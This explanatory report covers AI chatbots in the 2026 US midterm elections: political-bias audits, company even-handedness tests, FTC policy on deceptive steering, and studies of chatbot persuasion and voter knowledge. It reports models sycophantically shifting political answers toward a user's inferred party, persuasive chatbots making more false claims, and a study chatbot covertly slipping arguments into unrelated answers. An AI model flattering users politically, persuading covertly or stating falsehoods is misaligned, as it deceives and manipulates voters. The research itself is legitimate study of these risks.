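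Researchers can ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly to see whether answers change after a company updates its model or after an event in the campaign. Podimata helped do this in 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). As the study acknowledges, a drawback is that researchers with a fixed list of questions can't follow up on a strange answer. Voters can do so, and some got recommendations from chatbots only by asking again.

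When the researchers warned Hsu in September against drawing firm conclusions, they were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously. But Berinsky was already confident that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. Evidence that answers vary is enough to justify that caution, even before anyone can say which group gets the worse ones. In MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*, he adds that people like getting a single answer even if they don't say they trust AI. He worries most about voters who know a little about politics but not the details.

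The Princeton researchers cite the observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots. Such audits typically query models through an API, without the user's history. But invented users have an advantage, because researchers can change the party and nothing else. The Princeton study shows what happens when a person turns memory off, but not which stored details made the difference.

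### How companies and researchers measure a constant lean

Anthropic tests for even-handedness with pairs of mirror-image requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a set of prompts with 60 broad categories and nine types of task. An AI judge reads both answers and decides whether the model helped the two sides equally well. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which uses Anthropic's scoring rules, says the judge also rates how fully each answer complies and how much it hedges, such as by adding caveats or opposing arguments. The difference between the two sides' scores shows whether a model is more reluctant to argue for one of them. According to *Clash of Languages*, a model's neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt, so a good score in English doesn't guarantee a good one in Spanish.

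When Anthropic published this test in November 2025, it scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses questions on the same topics in neutral and politically charged language. An AI judge checks the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated at the time that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If about 6% of answers were political, as with Claude's conversations in September 2026, fewer than roughly 0.17% of those would show bias. That is still very low, but the figure depends on what OpenAI counts as bias. In its 2026 election statement, OpenAI describes itself as a leader in this kind of evaluation but gives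 no scores.

Independent researchers have often tested models with political questionnaires instead. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that such audits frequently find a left-liberal tilt, though its size depends on the topic, the model and the wording. Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) examines how much of this tilt is sycophancy.

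Researchers gave three questionnaires to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all six leaned left on all three. The largest had 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They then took the 500 questions on which the parties differed most and added a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

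| Who seemed to be asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One short sentence moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side. The sentence about a progressive Democrat had much less effect, partly because the models were already close to the Democrats. The effects of Hagar's notes about the user's party were similarly uneven.

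Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models were adapting to an assumed user even when the prompt didn't mention one. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when the person wasn't described, 87% when the person was described as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when described as a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the person, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the person as a university researcher barely changed the models' answers to the survey questions, which is consistent with the models having already assumed a similar user. Part of the left lean in such tests may therefore come from the models tailoring their answers to an assumed academic.

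This conclusion calls for caution. A model's account of what a user wants may not reflect what drives its answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. A model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, so some of the shift may be role-play. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also depended heavily on the test. Both did well in Anthropic's test of helping opposing sides write their arguments, but leaned left when a questionnaire made them choose an answer from a list. Asking for the case for and against each candidate is closer to Anthropic's test, while asking whether a candidate's immigration plan is a good idea is closer to the questionnaire.

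In Forum AI's and Hagar's tests with actual election questions, every model except Grok also leaned left. The direction is fairly consistent, but each group measured something different, so there is no single figure for how far a chatbot leans. An average can also hide a strong lean to the left on one issue and to the right on another.

### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment is a good standard when people disagree about values. A chatbot should be able to make a strong case both for and against voter ID laws. But if it makes an equally strong case that voting machines switched millions of votes, it treats a false claim as if it were as credible as a true one.

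Anthropic's hedging score illustrates the difficulty of measuring even-handedness when one side's claim is false. A careful model would add caveats to an essay defending a false claim but not to one defending a true claim. A judge that looks only for equal hedging would count this as a difference in treatment.

The Princeton study has a similar problem with its question "How have the tariffs affected the country?" If the evidence shows that tariffs mostly raised prices, an accurate answer reflects badly on the party that introduced them, and a judge looking for slant may score it as favouring the Democrats. Adding weaker evidence on the other side would bring the score closer to zero but make the answer worse, so a score away from zero isn't proof of bias by itself. This doesn't undermine the study's main result, since the facts about tariffs are the same with memory on or off.

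Researchers can also test whether a chatbot applies the same standard of evidence to both parties. They could describe two candidates with equally strong evidence against them, then swap the party labels. If the verdict changes, the label must have influenced it. This works well for invented candidates, but real ones rarely have such closely matched records. People will also still disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

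### Pressure from the federal government

The federal government is trying to influence how companies settle these questions. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that limits which models federal agencies can buy. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that the order's test of "ideological neutrality" could have opposite outcomes depending on who appeared to be asking. Agencies that gave their models no information about the user would have seen a left lean, while an official who introduced himself as a conservative Republican would have seen a right lean.

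The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration, reports that later that month Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Chatbots asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism had put Trump last, and Bailey suggested that this might be consumer fraud. There is no agreed way to make such a ranking, so a chatbot would probably have done better to explain that than to produce a list, but the lists are far from proof that a company deceived anyone.

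On 11 December 2025, Trump signed a second order, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC responded with its July 2026 proposal and invited comments until the end of that month. Under the proposal, steering a system "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without adequate disclosure is likely to be deceptive, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

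The FTC defends this as ordinary consumer protection. It argues that companies present their systems as effective and suitable for various tasks, and consumers reasonably expect them to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly distorts the answers is misleading its customers. The argument has some force for election questions in particular, because a deliberate slant would be hard to notice. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says companies could address the FTC's concerns with clear and conspicuous disclaimers, so the proposed policy apparently wouldn't prevent anyone from offering an openly partisan chatbot. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* also says that a policy statement is the least binding of the FTC's tools.

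Critics object to giving the government this role at all. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment and would make the agency "judge and jury over AI content". The New Republic raises a similar concern about who decides what counts as ideological.

The December order also criticised a Colorado law for allegedly making companies build ideological bias into their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law didn't expressly require this, but did require measures against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. In May 2026, the state's legislature replaced the anti-discrimination protections with disclosure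 requirements, according to The Present Age.

The FTC's proposal could in principle apply to a slant that the administration likes. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that steering may be deceptive regardless of the company's motive, and that the FTC lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers as one possible motive. A company that quietly made its chatbot more favorable to Republicans to avoid trouble with the federal government would seem to fit that description, though the FTC might not pursue it.

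It is harder to show that the pressure has changed any chatbot's answers. The Present Age's main example is Meta, which said when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 that leading AI models leaned left and that Llama 4's lean was comparable to Grok's. Törnberg and Schimmel's results partly support the idea that Llama 4 was different. On one questionnaire, scored from −2 on the left to +2 on the right, Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42, while the other five models scored between −1.10 and −1.23. But Meta released Llama 4 three months before the first executive order, so the order can't explain the difference. Earlier complaints from conservatives might explain it, or Meta's own view of what a neutral model should do.

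## Whether chatbots change what voters know and how they vote

A slanted or mistaken answer affects an election only if it changes what voters believe or do. The size of that change depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions. A campaign can tell a chatbot to persuade people, but a chatbot can also lean to one side without being told to. An ordinary assistant may simply answer a voter's questions, well or badly. Adam Johnson and Lisa Veldran used ordinary assistants, but the best-known experiments tested chatbots told to persuade.

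Research on whether chatbots change what voters know and how they vote includes two papers from December 2025 and a 2026 comparison of chatbots with expert human persuaders. A field experiment in the summer of 2026 tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that looked like an ordinary assistant. A few smaller studies tested chatbots with a political lean. Studies of political knowledge come closest to what most voters want from a chatbot.

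### Chatbots told to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 US citizens talk to an AI model in late August and early September 2024. The researchers told the model to build support for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to make people who already favoured that candidate more likely to vote, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation (Scientific American). They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

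*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts were about 10 points when the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points in a smaller US experiment on legalising psychedelics. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the US effect remained after a month.

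Much of the news coverage used a different figure, the share of people who changed their stated choice. After talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump said they would, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. For the pro-Harris chatbot, the figure was one in 21. Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*, describes these as shares of all participants, but they exclude people who already planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate.

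A four-point shift changes a vote only if the voter was near the middle. If 50 means no preference, someone who moves from 48 to 52 has switched sides, while someone who moves from 10 to 14 is still firmly opposed. This is how the chatbots could move the average rating but seldom change planned votes, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported.

Suppose 500 Harris voters and 500 Trump voters each talk to the other side's chatbot. If one in 21 Trump voters and one in 35 Harris voters switch sides, Harris gains about 24 votes and loses about 14. She then leads 510 to 490, or by two percentage points. If only the pro-Harris chatbot existed, she would lead by 48 votes. When the two sides' chatbots are equally persuasive, their effects largely cancel out, as those of campaign advertisements do.

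The Spokesman-Review reports that the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. The researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, so political bias in that tool could explain some of the difference. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the models "know" more on one side and therefore spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when told to be truthful.

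### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science on the same day as the Nature study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied why some chatbots persuade better than others. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

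The persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points on average. Some changes to the chatbot made far more difference than others:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
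| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of tailoring is surprising, because many people fear a chatbot will find the one argument that works on them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but Hackenburg and his colleagues had a much larger sample, which can reveal differences that smaller studies miss.

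The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they tested would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 6.6 of them inaccurate (29.7%), while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 0.9 of them inaccurate (16%). The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

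A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Chatbots against expert humans

These results don't show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The experiments covered 6,923 people and ten British policy questions. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

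The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for success. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. In a second study, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

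The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An ordinary chatbot also answers in long, fact-filled paragraphs, so it may have some of this persuasive power even when it isn't trying to win an argument.

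Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their conversation partner had made things up.

Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence. Donating is different from voting, but the result is evidence against the idea that participants only moved a slider to please the researchers.

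When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. A conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on a voter's opinions by November, but the effect of one held while filling in a ballot would have little time to fade.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

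In all of these experiments, people discussed a political question that researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled.

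Participants first used the chatbot for up to a month so they would get to know and trust it. In August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot from 5 August to 28 September | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income when the subject fitted | About autumn |
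| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and his colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. If someone asked which jobs AI might replace, the chatbot could add a sentence or two for or against such payments. Its instructions allowed this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening.

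Participants gave informed consent. The researchers told them they might see persuasive information but didn't reveal the chatbot's instructions. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. During the eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
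|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot proposal (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions are spread, so 0.034 is a tiny movement. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. They registered that test in advance, so the choice is legitimate, but the ordinary two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. The true effect may be as small as zero or as large as about twice the estimate, but an effect near that of the open conversation is very unlikely.

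The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave everyone in the study an economics story in a daily news digest, along with suggested questions about money and the economy. Even so, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

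Participants in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't send measurably fewer messages during the study. A company that used hidden persuasion on the public might lose some users, but perhaps not quickly.

Velez and his colleagues also counted conversations about the midterms by searching participants' messages for election terms and the names of candidates and ballot measures in the three states. They found 1,501 such conversations out of 202,521, or 0.74%. This is close to the 0.51% that Anthropic reported for Claude in late September.

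As with Claude, the share of people who discussed the midterms could be many times the share of conversations about them. The 1,501 conversations equal nearly one for every two participants, though some people must have had several. The count also stopped about five weeks before the election, when many voters hadn't seen a ballot.

### Why the field experiment found so much less

Both forms of persuasion were about the same topic, basic income, so the tenfold gap between them must come from how much persuasion people received, how attentive they were and when the researchers measured the result.

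The hidden-persuasion group received a much smaller dose. Assignment to this group raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as much as people in the open conversation, the average shift would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

The actual shift was about a fifth of that, so a brief mention must also have had much less effect than a full conversation. A typical hidden-persuasion conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. More frequent mentions didn't seem to make up for their brevity. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

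Attention probably matters too, because a sentence about basic income at the end of an answer about household budgets is easy to skip. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to defend social media, but paid participants to discuss that subject with it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as far as they did under eight weeks of hidden persuasion. That instruction also allowed a fuller argument, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

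The timing of the surveys favours open persuasion. Participants in that group answered immediately after their conversation, while someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have seen the last mention weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. Velez and his colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people chose their own conversations. But the effect in the social media test also faded, from 0.17 to 0.03 after about nine weeks. Surveying the open-persuasion group again a month later would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers had planned a second survey but cancelled it because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small.

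The experiment is good evidence that a company couldn't easily shift its users' opinions by slipping a few sentences into unrelated answers. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot to compare candidates, because they raise the subject themselves and read the answer to learn about it. They resemble the people in the open conversation in how much attention they pay and how much political content they see, but nobody has told their chatbot to persuade them.

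The topic affects how well the result applies to elections. Opinions on basic income are probably easier to change than a preference between two famous candidates, as the shifts suggest, which were larger on psychedelics than on Harris and Trump. But a voter may know even less about two candidates for county commission than about basic income.

Most political conversations with AI are requests for practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that looking for information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. When someone asks for help with a benefits form, a chatbot has little opportunity to make an argument about the Senate.

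Campaigns that run their own chatbots also have to get people to talk to them, as David Rand of Cornell University, who worked on both December papers, points out in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge different kinds of campaign contact. People rated contact by an AI chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human, and trusted the organisation behind it less. But the use of AI didn't clearly reduce their willingness to take part, the measure that matters most for reach.

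### Chatbots that lean without being told to persuade

A general chatbot with a political lean could reach people who would never talk to a campaign's chatbot. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a test in which people read summaries of historical events that popular chatbots had written in response to simple questions. The summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and notes that they occurred even when the information was accurate.

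Researchers at the University of Washington gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats deliberately biased versions of ChatGPT and asked for their opinions on obscure issues such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The chatbots moved people's views, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. Few participants probably had firm opinions on such issues, so the test resembles a vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure more than a vote for president. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that framed public spending in terms of particular values also changed people's budget choices more than a neutral chatbot did. That study had only 336 participants, and the paper calls it exploratory.

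*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less convincing to those who had reason to think it politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so suspicion of bias made people less receptive to accurate information. Public complaints about biased chatbots could therefore help protect voters from a chatbot's misleading claims but also make them less likely to accept its corrections.

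Sycophancy raises the opposite concern, that chatbots will make people surer of what they already believe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this with 1,968 people and found that GPT-4 could make them less certain of their political attitudes but not more certain. This seems at odds with the number-guessing experiment in which an agreeable chatbot raised people's confidence. Perhaps people who have often heard their own side's arguments gain little confidence from hearing them again, while someone with a new guess about a number sequence, or a first impression of an unknown candidate, can more easily become overconfident.

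### What voters learn

Most people who asked chatbots about the election wanted facts about the candidates, so the effect on knowledge may matter more than persuasion. The most direct evidence comes from a British study by Luettgau and colleagues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026). People who used conversational AI in the study gained as much political knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves.

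This suggests that voters who switch from a search engine to a chatbot end up about as well informed on average, and perhaps save some time. Chatbots would make voters better informed overall only if they attract people who wouldn't have searched. That is plausible for a long midterm ballot, but undecided voters, who need the information most, were the least likely to plan to use a chatbot.

The result may also not hold in obscure races, where a chatbot is more likely to fill gaps with guesses. A test on down-ballot candidates would have to compare participants' beliefs after using the chatbot with the candidates' records.

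Asking people whether they learned something is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people tried a prototype voting advice application built as a chatbot. They largely agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards (median rating 5 out of 7). Daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as people who rarely or never used chatbots. The daily users may have been better at asking questions, or just more inclined to think well of chatbots.

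People's ratings of how much they learned can be misleading. In experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A voter who receives ten claims about a candidate, three of them false, may feel better informed than one who receives five true claims.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined changes in political knowledge and confidence, and concluded that they depended more on users' engagement and belief in their own ability to understand politics than on the quality of the explanations. This suggests that a voter who asks follow-up questions will learn more than one who asks for a finished list, and that chatbots could widen the gap between people who are comfortable with politics and people who aren't. But a chatbot that explains an unfamiliar office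 in plain words might narrow that gap.

### What could matter in a real race

Even a strong effect on the people who ask has little influence on a result if few people ask, or if the effects on different voters cancel out. In a race between candidates A and B,

change in A's lead = 2 × share of voters who ask × (share of askers who switch to A − share who switch to B).

Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Suppose 5,000 people vote in a school board race between candidates A and B, and 5% of them, or 250, ask a chatbot about it. If 50 of these switch to A and nobody switches to B, A's lead grows by 100 votes, or two percentage points. If 25 switch each way, the lead doesn't change.

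A two-point shift can decide only a close race, but midterm ballots include many thousands of local contests, and some of them must be close. In a non-partisan race for judge, a chatbot's answer may be the only thing a voter has read about the candidates. Some of these voters would otherwise have left the race blank, so their votes add to one candidate's total without reducing the other's.

The effect of chatbot advice on an election depends as much on whether voters receive the same answer as on how many ask. If each of the 250 voters followed separate advice that was equally likely to favour A or B, one candidate would typically lead among them by about 16 votes (√250) by chance. If the chatbot recommended A to all of them and they followed the recommendation, A would lead by 250 votes.

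Chatbots are probably most likely to give different voters the same answer in obscure races. They tend to adapt their answers to a voter's party or main issue, but with two unknown candidates for a parks board, they have little information to adapt, and the candidate with the clearer website may come out ahead in every conversation.

None of these studies measured whether chatbots affected the results of 3 November. Velez and his colleagues finished their final survey on 1 October and asked about basic income rather than candidates. The Princeton researchers who tested ChatGPT accounts up to Election Day recorded the chatbot's answers, not how its users voted, and Anthropic's figures for that day count conversations.

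Chatbots' effect on votes is difficult to measure because official records show who voted but not for whom. Researchers would have to ask people how they voted and trust their answers. They could randomly choose half the voters in a race, give them a chatbot to research it with, and compare the two groups' reported votes. To reliably detect a two-point difference in a candidate's support, they would need roughly 10,000 voters in each group. Many of the local races where a chatbot could make the most difference have too few voters for that.
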